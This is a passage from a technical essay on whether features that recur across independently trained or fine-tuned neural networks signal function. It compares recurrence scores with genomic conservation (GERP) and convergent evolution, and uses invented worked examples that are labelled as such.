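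A second test did not need human labels. The photographs cover 1,854 types of object, with 12 images of each, so the researchers could compute how much of a dimension's variation lies between types. This share was about 78% in the top tenth of dimensions by recurrence and about 29% in the bottom tenth. Over all dimensions, the rank correlation between this share and recurrence was 0.63. The choice of images probably contributes to this result, since a collection organised by object type has a lot of variation between types that a factorisation can pick up. Photographs of landscapes or textures might produce a different set of recurring dimensions.

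These findings somewhat support the idea that recurrence separates meaningful features from accidents of training. But a feature's being easy to describe is only weak evidence that it is useful to the network. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised language models can have good descriptions, and Paulo and Belrose found a well-described latent that disappeared when they retrained the SAE.

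### Agreement with brains and behaviour

Chen and Bonner also tested whether the components that networks share are present in human brains. They used recordings from eight people who had each seen the same 872 photographs, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They predicted each network component from activity in the visual cortex, with the same kind of regression as before. Most components were hard to predict from either other networks or brain activity. The components with the highest recurrence were by far the easiest to predict from brain activity, in all eight people and every network layer sampled.

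Untrained networks provide a check on whether shared components match brain activity simply because they are easy to predict from anything. Their most widely shared components were also easy to predict from one another, but were much harder to predict from brain activity than the shared components of trained networks. Predictability alone therefore cannot explain the match, and training must have added something that networks and brains have in common.

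The shared components also account for most of a network's overall resemblance to the brain. When Chen and Bonner kept fewer than ten of a network's most recurrent components, its similarity to the visual cortex hardly changed. This does not show whether the network could still classify images with so few components.

Mahner and colleagues found the same connection in macaques. Models with higher average recurrence better predicted recordings from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects ($r=0.74$). They also agreed better with people's choices of the odd one out of three images ($r=0.76$). When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half by recurrence, the more recurrent half predicted 42% of the human choices and the less recurrent half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Mahner and colleagues cite *Universality of representation in biological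 and artificial neural networks* (2024), in which Hosseini and colleagues similarly concluded that structure shared between models fits the human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model.

Agreement between brains and networks is harder to attribute to the biases of gradient descent than agreement among networks, because brains and networks do not share weights, a training algorithm or an architecture. But both are shown photographs of things that people find interesting. Developers also choose tasks and labels that matter to people, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of models has this bias.

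They also found that further training on human similarity judgements raised average recurrence in eight of nine models, which fits either explanation. If recurrence reflects structure in the visual world, human judgements would contain that structure, and training on them would pass it to the models. If most models in the collection already have a human bias, making one more human-like would also move it closer to the others. Testing networks trained on images with little human relevance, such as satellite or microscope data, might help decide between the two explanations.

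### Whether the network depends on recurring features

The nearest equivalent to a harmful mutation is a change to the network that damages a feature and raises the loss. Few studies have measured this directly, and the indirect measures disagree.

Gurnee and colleagues point to weight norm, the overall size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. Universal neurons typically have large norms for their layer. But the researchers found that most of the neurons with the largest norms were fairly uninteresting and responded mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text. Large norms may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons contribute much to predictions.

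They also changed the activity of a few neurons directly. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has the 15th-largest norm but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Fixing its activation at higher values made predictions less certain but left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. Twenty randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers did not show this effect as strongly. Another neuron, in layer 4, makes a head in the next layer attend more to the start of the text, which reduces the head's output.

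These experiments show convincingly what particular neurons do. But the researchers chose those neurons for their weights, and did not compare the effect of removing universal neurons with that of removing others. Duplicate neurons would complicate that comparison, because if ten neurons respond to the same word, removing one may barely change the loss even though the network depends on the feature.

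Mahner and colleagues tested a different kind of importance by removing each dimension in turn and measuring how much worse the remaining 49 reconstructed the model's table of image similarities. The correlation between this loss of accuracy and recurrence was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within individual models was 0.08. Rare dimensions therefore account for about as much of a model's similarity structure as common ones.

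This result is clear evidence that recurrence does not identify the largest parts of a representation. It is weaker evidence about whether recurrence identifies the parts a network uses, because a network can represent something prominently without using it. Similarly, most of the human genome shows no sign of constraint, so a method that measured importance by length would rank neutral DNA far above genes.

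Among the 101 models with available ImageNet classification accuracies, accuracy also had almost no correlation with average recurrence (−0.04). If recurrent dimensions contributed most to classification, one might expect models with more of them to classify better. But many other things affect accuracy, and a model could need only a few such dimensions.

Bali and colleagues set the output of each attention head to zero in one copy of each model and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this change with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be negative, particularly in later layers, so the heads that other copies reproduced least well were, if anything, slightly more important.

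The evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion. A layer in these models has 8, 12 or 16 heads, and a correlation across 8 heads has a standard error of about 0.38 when there is no true relationship. Perplexity was measured on only 100 short prompts. Redundancy could also produce the negative trend. Stable heads tend to resemble others in their layer, so the remaining heads may compensate when one is removed, while a head with an unusual pattern has no substitute. Removing groups of similar heads together would test this. Still, the result does not support the idea that recurrence indicates importance.

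Changing the optimiser in the same study provided stronger evidence that recurrence can vary independently of function. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a common optimiser, and with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The architecture, data and task were the same. AdamW clearly increased stability in the deeper models and in the attention-only models, while perplexity typically hardly changed. So a feature's recurrence score could rise because the optimiser is more strongly biased towards some solutions among those that are equally good, as happened when Shi and colleagues added weight decay to linear autoencoders.

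Weight norm is similarly hard to use as a general substitute for importance. Universal neurons have large norms, but Bali and colleagues found that layers whose heads have larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tend to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (A two-layer configuration supplies only two points, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.) The two findings do not contradict each other, because the first compares neurons within a layer and the second compares whole layers.

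The best evidence that reproducible features affect the output comes from the ablation test by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which removing stable SAE latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. But the test measured stability across repeated extractions from a single network, so a stable latent can still be specific to that network.

| Study | What recurs | Test of importance | Relation to recurrence |
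|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons | Size of the weights | Positive |
| Chen and Bonner | Principal components | Match with human brain activity | Strongly positive in trained networks |
| Mahner and colleagues | Factorised dimensions | Interpretability | Positive |
| Mahner and colleagues | Factorised dimensions | Match with macaque neurons and human choices | Positive |
| Mahner and colleagues | Factorised dimensions | Contribution to image similarities | Almost none |
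| Bali and colleagues | Attention heads | Rise in perplexity after removal | Weakly negative |
| Trott | 1-back heads | Not tested | Unknown |

The positive results mostly concern what a feature represents, while results that measure its contribution to the network are neutral or slightly negative. This is consistent with the view that a recurring feature reflects something in the data that many networks learn, but it does not yet justify inferring that the network needs the feature.

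Testing whether recurrence indicates function would require measuring recurrence and causal effect on the same features. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott describes his measure of 1-back heads as purely behavioural. He says that establishing function requires an intervention, such as checking whether removing the corresponding circuits changes the behaviour of different models in similar ways. For the proposed score, one could pair latents with high excess recurrence with latents that have low excess recurrence but similar stability ceilings, activation frequencies and activation sizes, then remove each latent from the reference network along with any near-duplicates. If recurrence indicates function, removing the more recurrent latent in each pair should raise the loss more. Removing the matched latents from the other networks as well would show whether features that look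 the same also have the same effect.

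## Networks that descend from a common ancestor

The networks compared so far started from separate random weights, so they had no inherited features to keep or lose. A feature can be preserved only if an ancestor already had it and there was enough time for it to change. Networks that descend from the same trained network meet both conditions, and GERP's tree and neutral drift then have plausible counterparts.

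Researchers can obtain such a family in several ways. They can copy a network at a training checkpoint and continue training the copies with different random choices. Developers can fine-tune one base model for several purposes by training it further on smaller, more specialised data sets. A single network can also continue training after its loss has levelled off, which makes its earlier checkpoints the ancestors of its later ones.

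Matching is easier within a family, because each descendant begins with its ancestor's neurons in the same order. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses this by running the base model's SAE, unchanged, on the model during fine-tuning. It defines a latent's mean drift as the average absolute change in its activation from the base model.

### From a family tree to a score

Researchers know the tree exactly when they branch the training runs themselves, but it can be uncertain for public models, because developers report a model's parent voluntarily and nobody checks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) recovers the tree from the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants partly retain the increase. Given the fine-tuning examples and the root of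 the tree, the method found the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. It excludes merged models, which have two or more parents and so do not fit a tree.

Saved checkpoints provide an advantage that biologists lack. GERP++ has to sum over every possible ancestral base, but a researcher with the ancestral networks can measure the change along each branch directly. Suppose a feature has direction $u$ at the start of a branch and $v$ at the end. If training noise keeps turning the direction slightly, with no preferred way to turn, the expected cosine falls exponentially:

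$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)]=e^{-\ell}.$$

Here $\ell$ grows in proportion to time if the rate is constant, and its values add across successive branches, as GERP's branch lengths do. To estimate $\ell$ for a branch, one would select features whose removal leaves the loss unchanged, average their cosines over the branch, and take $-\ln$ of the average. The sum of $\ell$ over all branches is the neutral rate, $n$. For a single feature, summing $-\ln\cos(u,v)$ over the branches and dividing by $n$ gives $r$, and the score is again $n(1-r)$.

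All the numbers in this example are invented. An ancestor trains for 10,000 more steps, producing an intermediate checkpoint. Descendants 1 and 2 each start from that checkpoint and train for another 10,000 steps on code. Descendants 3 and 4 each start directly from the ancestor and train for 20,000 steps on children's stories. The table gives the cosine between each feature's direction at the start of each branch and its direction at the end.

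| Branch | Neutral features | Closing brackets | Python exceptions | Words beginning with "Tro" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to intermediate | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Intermediate to 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate to 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Ancestor to 3 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Ancestor to 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Total change | 1.40 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
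| Ratio, $r$ | 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The bracket feature has changed at about an eighth of the neutral rate, so it scores close to the maximum of 1.40. The exception feature is well preserved in the two networks that continued training on code, but its score is close to neutral because the other two lost it. Treating the four descendants as separate lineages would count the shared 10,000 steps twice and raise $n$ to 1.60.

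### When branches stop diverging

The usefulness of a family depends on when its branches separate. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image networks for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random image alterations. They then mixed the final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error barrier,

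$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big),$$

where $E$ is the error rate. A barrier near zero means that the copies lie in the same basin, a region of low error that a straight line can cross. When larger networks branched at the first step, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared if ResNet-20 branched after 3% of training, or ResNet-50 after 20%. This was not because later copies had less time to diverge. In tests on two of the smaller networks, giving the copies a full training run after the split made no visible difference.

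Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on identical data in identical order, but disturbed the weights of one. Changing a single weight at initialisation produced a barrier between the copies in ResNet-20. The same disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so the copies probably differed in what they computed, not just in the order of their neurons. Networks that share only their starting weights may therefore resemble unrelated networks more than closely related ones.

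Branching late causes a different problem. Two species keep diverging at neutral sites after they separate, but Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* that the predictions of sibling networks do not. They trained ResNet-20 siblings at a constant learning rate and measured how often their predictions disagreed. Disagreement had levelled off by around 200 epochs (passes through the data), at a lower level for siblings that had separated later. Two pairs with equally long branches can therefore differ by different amounts.

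The networks' internal workings may still be changing. Fort and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input would affect the output for another. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then slowly and steadily. For a GERP-style score, the best branch point seems to be after the barrier has vanished but well before the end of training. However, nobody appears to have tracked individual features through such an experiment.

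### Features in fine-tuned families

The most direct evidence on inherited features comes from Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. They merged the two fine-tuned models by interpolating between their weights, then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four models. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a latent in the child model.

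Only 959 features of the base model, about 6% of its latents, persisted into either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features to its parents. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features that passed from the base model through the Lua model to the merged model track punctuation. A feature for assigning values to variables persisted in every model, even the one fine-tuned on stories.

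The 6% figure probably understates the share of features that survived. Horn and Elliott do not report training a second SAE on the base model, so some features may be missing only because an SAE failed to find them again. If a second SAE on the base model had recovered only 30% of the latents, as Paulo and Belrose found in one layer of Llama under a different matching rule, the corrected share would be about 20%. The SAEs were also trained on different mixtures of text, because each one's training data included the text used to fine-tune its model.

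A feature can also fall below the threshold without disappearing. Horn and Elliott report that a latent for Python exceptions vanished in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of 0.41. But a latent that kept all its old activity and became active on six times as many tokens would also have a correlation of about 0.41. The closest match does respond to "except" and is much more active on other tokens, so fine-tuning may have broadened the feature, or the new SAE may have merged it with others.

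In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, producing four models with a common ancestor. The raw activations barely changed direction, with average cosines of at least 0.96 between the base and fine-tuned models. The latents of a frozen sparse autoencoder changed much more. For the inference task, the average cosine between the full sets of latent activations fell to 0.56 at layer 22.

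Chopra interprets this as a rewriting of features that isn't visible in the raw activations. Part of the measured change could come from the SAE itself, because each latent switches on at a threshold, so a slight change in the activations can turn many latents on or off. Adding random noise of the same size as that change to the base model's activations would measure this effect. In a more extreme case, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary effectively collapsed on an image-and-text model after standard fine-tuning. Features can therefore look lost under a frozen SAE when they are still present but the dictionary no longer fits the activations.

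Chopra also found changes in features with no obvious connection to the task. Programming features made up four of the 10 features that switched on or off at layer 22 for the inference task, and five of the 20 for mathematics. These counts are too small to be more than weak evidence about how common such changes are. But features that a task does not need are the natural candidates for neutral features, so it matters that some of them change.

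A feature is neutral on a fine-tuning branch if removing it leaves the fine-tuning loss unchanged, whatever the effect on the base model's original loss. For example, a feature for Python exceptions helps a model predict Python code, but losing it does not increase the loss on children's stories.

Large changes can also be useful. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and found that the main shifts affected a small set of latents tied to specific capabilities. A negative score would be ambiguous for such latents, since they may have changed quickly because training improved them.

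### Drift when performance stays level

In neuroscience, representational drift is a gradual change in what individual neurons respond to while an animal's behaviour stays the same. Something similar happens in artificial networks. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that feature directions in language models kept moving after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training.

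Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, measured a drift rate by branching several continuations from one trained network and giving each a different random sequence of inputs. The rate was the slope at which representations of the same input became less similar over time. Measuring a neutral rate would require a similar procedure, but Pashakhanloo tracked representations of inputs and did not test which features affect the loss.

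The networks in the study kept changing because each new example slightly disturbed the weights, even though the average loss could fall no further. Parts of the input that the task ignores contributed to the disturbance. In a linear autoencoder with $n_{in}$ inputs and a hidden layer of $p$ neurons, the drift rate was approximately

$$D\approx\frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{32}(p-1)(n_{in}-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the variance of the ignored inputs, assumed small compared with the variance of the inputs that matter. Simulations agreed closely with the theory.

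*Stability through plasticity* models neutral change even more directly, representing drift as random movement of the weights in directions that do not affect the required output. This separates drift from learning by construction, whereas in a real training run the two happen together.

### When drift has a direction

Weight changes that barely affect the loss can still tend in one direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a small network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, adding random noise to each weight update. The loss quickly levelled off, but over a much longer period more and more hidden neurons became inactive, while the rest responded more specifically to the agent's position.

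Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. Nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed movement among solutions with low loss. They argue that an undirected phase follows, in which overall activity is stable but individual neurons still change what they respond to. Gradient descent without noise produced no change after the initial learning.

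A loss with two weights shows how the direction arises. Let

$$L(x,y)=(xy)^2.$$

Every point with $y=0$ has zero loss, so movement along that line appears neutral. Suppose the network is at $x=2$ and noise moves $y$ to $0.1$. Gradient descent pushes the network in the direction $(-0.04,-0.8)$. If noise moves $y$ to $-0.1$ instead, the push is $(-0.04,0.8)$. The large second component returns $y$ to zero, but the small first component reduces $x$ in both cases. Repeated noise therefore moves the network towards smaller $x$, where the valley is flatter, so the same noise raises the loss less.

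This would distort a neutral rate, because descendants could lose the same redundant feature for the same reason without inheriting the loss. Comparing two descendants with each other provides a check. If their features have turned randomly and independently since the two left their ancestor, the expected cosine between them is the product of their expected cosines with the ancestor. In the worked example, neutral features in descendants 3 and 4 have an average cosine of 0.67 with the ancestor, so their average cosine with each other should be about 0.45. An average of 0.80 would show that both had moved the same way. One could also start the branches after overall activity has stabilised, though reaching that point may take far longer than the original training.

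Other sources of direction are possible. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* rejected naive neutral drift and suggests that weights keep moving slowly away from the origin because the usual classification loss creates basins that extend outwards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses "drift" in a different sense from GERP, to describe overwhelmingly one-directional changes in the licence, language and task of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

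### Choosing neutral features and a clock

An essential feature can rotate without changing the network's output if the later weights rotate to compensate. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* prevented this compensation by freezing the output weights while the hidden weights drifted randomly. Performance deteriorated, but it held up when learning continued to adjust both sets of weights. A score based only on cosines could therefore class an essential feature as neutral. Fitting one rotation to the whole layer and scoring only the remaining change would reduce this problem. It would also lower the neutral rate, because neutral features partly rotate with the layer too.

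The features chosen as neutral need to resemble the scored features in several other ways:

- They should have similar stability ceilings. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, so choosing features by their small effect would favour unstable ones. Extraction noise would then look like rapid drift and raise every other feature's score.
- They should be active at similar rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* found slower drift for inputs that the network saw more often.
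- They should come from the same layer. *Network structure stabilizes neural manifolds under representational drift* reports that drift increased with depth when deep networks continued training after their performance had levelled off.
- They should be active on the data used for that branch. A French feature that is never active during fine-tuning on Lua may stay the same because few updates affect it, like a DNA site with a low mutation rate.

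Removing every feature in turn to find those with little effect would take a lot of compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) estimates the effects from gradients and uses a crosscoder to link features across successive checkpoints. Such estimates could produce a shortlist of low-effect features, and only those features and their near-duplicates would then be removed to test their effects directly.

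Short fine-tuning runs make almost every feature look preserved. If neutral features have a cosine of 0.98 with the ancestor on each of four separate branches, $n$ is only 0.08, which is the highest score any feature can get. Extraction noise could easily be larger than that. GERP's formula keeps a short tree from producing high scores only if the neutral rate is estimated from the same branches. Some training methods also enforce preservation. The CLIP study kept the original dictionary usable by penalising changes in the model's representations, so a feature's survival there would be weak evidence that the task needs it.

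Training steps are a poor substitute for elapsed time. Under Pashakhanloo's formula, doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times as fast. Chopra's measurements also suggest an uneven pace, though they describe whole sets of latents rather than neutral features. At layer 22, between 51% and 78% of the change in latent cosines over 2,000 training examples, measured by $-\ln\cos$, occurred in the first 400, whereas a steady rate would give 20%.

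Weight distance does not solve the problem. Kwok and colleagues found that it closely tracked the loss barrier between image networks, but had little or no relation to the barrier between fine-tuned language models. *PhyloLM* (2024), which treats the tokens that models generate as variants of a gene, and *LLM DNA* both build trees from differences in behaviour instead. *LLM DNA* suggests that the Qwen and Gemma families evolve faster than Llama. But the tree-building method turns any table of distances into a tree, whether or not the models inherited weights from one another, and a change in important features would also lengthen a branch. Estimating each branch's length from its own neutral features avoids the need for a clock, provided those features really are neutral.

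### What is kept and what is found again

Comparing networks that descend from a common ancestor can show that training preserves a feature once a network has it, but not whether another network would have learned the feature, because all the descendants started with it. Adding descendants improves the estimate for that ancestor, but the sample still contains only one ancestor. Independent runs show which features training finds repeatedly, but not which ones would persist if they could change without raising the loss.

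Differences between the two scores could be informative. A feature that descendants preserve but independent networks seldom learn may have arisen by chance in one run, with later layers then coming to depend on it. A search for recurring features would miss it. If many independent runs learn a feature but descendants readily lose it, the feature may be easy to learn and to replace.

Researchers could compute both scores in one experiment. The ten PolyPythias runs of a given size already provide independent ancestors, and researchers could train several copies of a late checkpoint from each run further. They would first match features across the ten ancestors, then measure how well each ancestor's descendants preserve them. If the descendants of different ancestors preserve the same features, the result is less likely to be an accident of one starting point.

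## Where the comparison with natural selection fails

GERP measures conservation, but agreement among independently trained networks is convergence, which biologists test for differently.

### Convergence and the echolocation dispute

Convergence can be good evidence of function. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* (2023) explains that a complex trait is very unlikely to originate several times unless the lineages were under a shared selection pressure. In one respect convergence is better evidence than conservation, because a low mutation rate can explain why a base stayed unchanged but not why birds and bats both evolved wings.

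The argument is much weaker for small changes. A position in a protein can hold any one of only 20 amino acids. If two lineages both replace the same amino acid, and the 19 alternatives are equally likely, their replacements will match by chance one time in 19. The true rate is probably higher, because some amino acids replace each other more readily than others.

The best-known dispute about this concerns echolocation, which bats and toothed whales evolved separately. Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, compared 2,326 genes across 22 mammals. For each amino acid position, they calculated how well the data fitted the accepted species tree and how well they fitted a false tree that grouped the echolocating bats with the dolphin. Their measure was the difference in log-likelihood,

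$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{species}}-\ell_{\text{false}}.$$

A negative average across a gene suggests convergence, because shared changes make the echolocators look like close relatives. The average was negative for 392 genes with the bat–dolphin tree, and for 824 with a second false tree that grouped only the echolocating bats. After further tests, Parker and colleagues reported signs of convergence in nearly 200 genes. Support for the bat–dolphin tree was also stronger among 21 genes linked to hearing than among randomly chosen genes. They used simulated neutral sequences and random alternative trees as controls.

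Thomas and Hahn (2015), in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, objected that other kinds of change can also favour the false tree. They counted convergent substitutions directly in 6,400 genes for every pair of species among nine mammals. The most useful comparison was with the cow, which does not echolocate but is closely related to the dolphin, so the microbat, an echolocating bat, has had equally long to diverge from both.

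| | Microbat and dolphin | Microbat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent changes | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Of these, genes with signs of positive selection in both species | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.0%) |
| Sensory genes with convergent changes, out of 105 | 22 | 22 |

More than half of the genes in the dolphin comparison also appeared in the cow comparison. Only 14 genes had convergent changes in the two echolocators and in no other pair, and none of them has a known sensory function. Across all pairs, the number of convergent changes closely followed the number of positions where both species had changed in different ways ($R^2=0.88$), and the echolocators fit this pattern. Thomas and Hahn also cite Zou and Zhang (2015), who found that the original likelihood measure gave the same distribution for echolocating bats and the cow. Only 19 of the 117 genes that Parker and colleagues ranked highest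 for bats and dolphins contained any convergent substitution in the new data.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed that many of the convergent changes matter for echolocation, according to *WGCCRR* (2024), which describes a tool for such screens. These include changes in prestin, a protein that amplifies sound in the inner ear. The screen also picked out prestin, but its overall count did not show that echolocation caused the convergence.

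A study of networks could easily repeat the mistake by comparing networks that share a task only with simulated chance. The counterpart of the cow is a network that differs in the task but is otherwise as similar as possible. Suppose a researcher suspects that networks trained to recognise animals share a fur feature because the task requires it. Let $a_i$ be the share of other animal networks in which feature $i$ has a match, and $b_i$ the share among networks trained on the same photographs to recognise places. The task-specific excess is

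$$a_i-b_i.$$

In an invented example, the fur feature matches in 18 of 20 animal networks and 6 of 20 place networks, so its excess is $0.90-0.30=0.60$. An edge feature that matches in 19 of 20 networks in each group has an excess of zero. The two groups need the same architecture, size and amount of training, just as the cow and the dolphin had to be equally distant from the microbat.

This control has an advantage over networks trained on shuffled labels because both groups learn a real task. A lower match rate in the second group is therefore less likely to reflect a harder optimisation problem. Chen and Bonner's nine networks trained on different tasks could be a starting point. A feature could score zero because both tasks need it, so a zero score would not mean that the feature is useless.

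### Gradient descent does not select among networks

Purifying selection needs a population, whereas gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ of one network directly:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the loss. A step strengthens a feature if a slightly stronger version would lower the loss at that moment, given what the rest of the network does. Later changes may make the feature almost redundant, and the update never measures what removing it entirely would cost.

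Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) provide a clear example in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks to combine reorderings of five objects. The 120 possible reorderings form a group called $S_5$, and the network has to give the result of applying two in sequence. A representation of this group assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The sign representation uses a single number, 1 for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The standard representation assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each reordering.

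Across 50 seeds, networks learned the standard and sign representations most often. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the loss was 0.0000024. Removing the neurons' standard component raised it to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that guessing would give. Removing the sign component raised it only to 0.0009. A recurrence score would rank both representations highly, although this network depends far more on the standard one.

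The sign representation probably recurs because it is easy to learn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tracked 20 networks on the same task. The networks memorised their training examples by step 390, but the median network did not generalise to new pairs until step 64,050. At step 10,000, the sign representation made up 96% of the part of the output that reflected the group's structure. Knowing only the sign leaves 60 possible answers, so a network using only the sign cannot achieve an accuracy above 1/60.

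Features can compete inside a single network, which is a closer parallel to selection. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks that add numbers modulo $p$, where the count returns to zero on reaching $p$, as on a clock. Such a network can arrange the numbers around a circle at any of $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies if $p$ is an odd prime. All the circles are faintly present in the random starting weights, but usually only three to five survive training. A circle's survival rate correlated with its initial strength at 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived nearly every time.

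The "fittest" frequencies here are those that start strongest or grow quickest. When $p$ is prime, relabelling the numbers turns the circle for any frequency into the circle for any other, so no frequency is inherently more useful. The frequencies do compete, but the outcome does not show which features the task needs.

Weight decay offers the best reply to this objection. A weight that the loss does nothing to maintain falls to about

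$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

of its original size after $t$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so a surviving feature has presumably lowered the loss. How strong this pressure is depends on the settings. Over 100,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1 reduce an unsupported weight to less than 0.01% of its size, whereas a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01 leave 90% of it.

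Even strong weight decay does not guarantee that a surviving feature matters much. The sign representation survived in networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained with weight decay. Without it, the loss is 0.0009, which is tiny compared with the loss from guessing but nearly 400 times the network's final loss. That difference may be enough for training to keep the feature. GERP has a similar weakness, since sites where mutations do little harm can reach the maximum score.

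Removing a feature from a trained network shows only whether that network depends on it. Preventing networks from using the feature throughout training shows whether they can learn the task without it, which is a closer test of whether the task requires it. Jeong and colleagues did this by restricting the networks' input embeddings to chosen representations at every step. If the allowed representations do not distinguish $K$ of the reorderings from the one that changes nothing, accuracy on the combining task cannot exceed $1/K$. Across 163 restricted set-ups, which included other groups and tasks, accuracy levelled off an average of 3% from the predicted ceiling. Nobody can calculate such a ceiling for an SAE latent in a language model, and repeating the training for each latent would take a great deal of compute.

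### Shared conditions can produce agreement

Networks that differ only in their seed have the same data, tokeniser, architecture and optimiser, and any of these could make a feature recur. A tokeniser that splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" may lead every model that uses it to learn a feature for rejoining the pieces. A model whose tokeniser keeps the word whole would have less need for one. Training networks from more seeds does not identify the cause, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the probability of a match under those shared conditions.

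The final layer of a classifier shows how much agreement the training objective can produce. Late in training, the average activations of the classes often become equally spaced, an arrangement known as neural collapse. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from their common centre, is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

or about −0.11 for ten classes. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) credits the explanation of why independently trained networks reach the same arrangement to Mixon and colleagues (2022). Their model treats the final activations as free variables, so it derives the spacing without using the content of the images. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly on this geometry after learning to classify quite different things.

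Architecture can have a similar effect without any training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks with human brain scans. In V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, untrained networks matched the scans better than networks trained with backpropagation. Their correlation was 0.031 higher, and the standard deviation across five seeds was at most 0.006. In areas involved in recognising objects, the untrained networks had the lowest scores, though the differences in one of these areas were inconclusive. Agreement with the brain is therefore not always evidence that training produced a useful feature.

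Researchers can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. The match rates below are invented.

| Networks compared with the reference | Feature for rejoining split words | Feature for sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed differs | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Different tokeniser | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Different architecture | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Different optimiser | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Different training text | 0.90 | 0.40 |

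In the first row alone, the two features look almost equally universal. The other rows suggest that one depends on the tokeniser and the other on the text. With five networks per row, this design needs 25 networks besides the reference. Testing every combination of two options for each of the four conditions would need 80, but would also show whether the conditions interact, for example whether a new tokeniser matters only in small models.

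A feature that exists because of the tokeniser can still be useful to every network that uses that tokeniser. Shared training conditions are therefore a problem only when a researcher concludes that a feature is useful merely because it recurs, or assumes the result holds for networks trained under other conditions. But varying all the conditions lowers the scores of features that only some kinds of network need, just as turnover lowers the GERP scores of DNA that is functional in only some lineages.

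### Some solutions are easier to find

A solution can also recur because many different settings of the weights produce it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes this with the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. If weights are drawn at random, the probability of a function $f$ is

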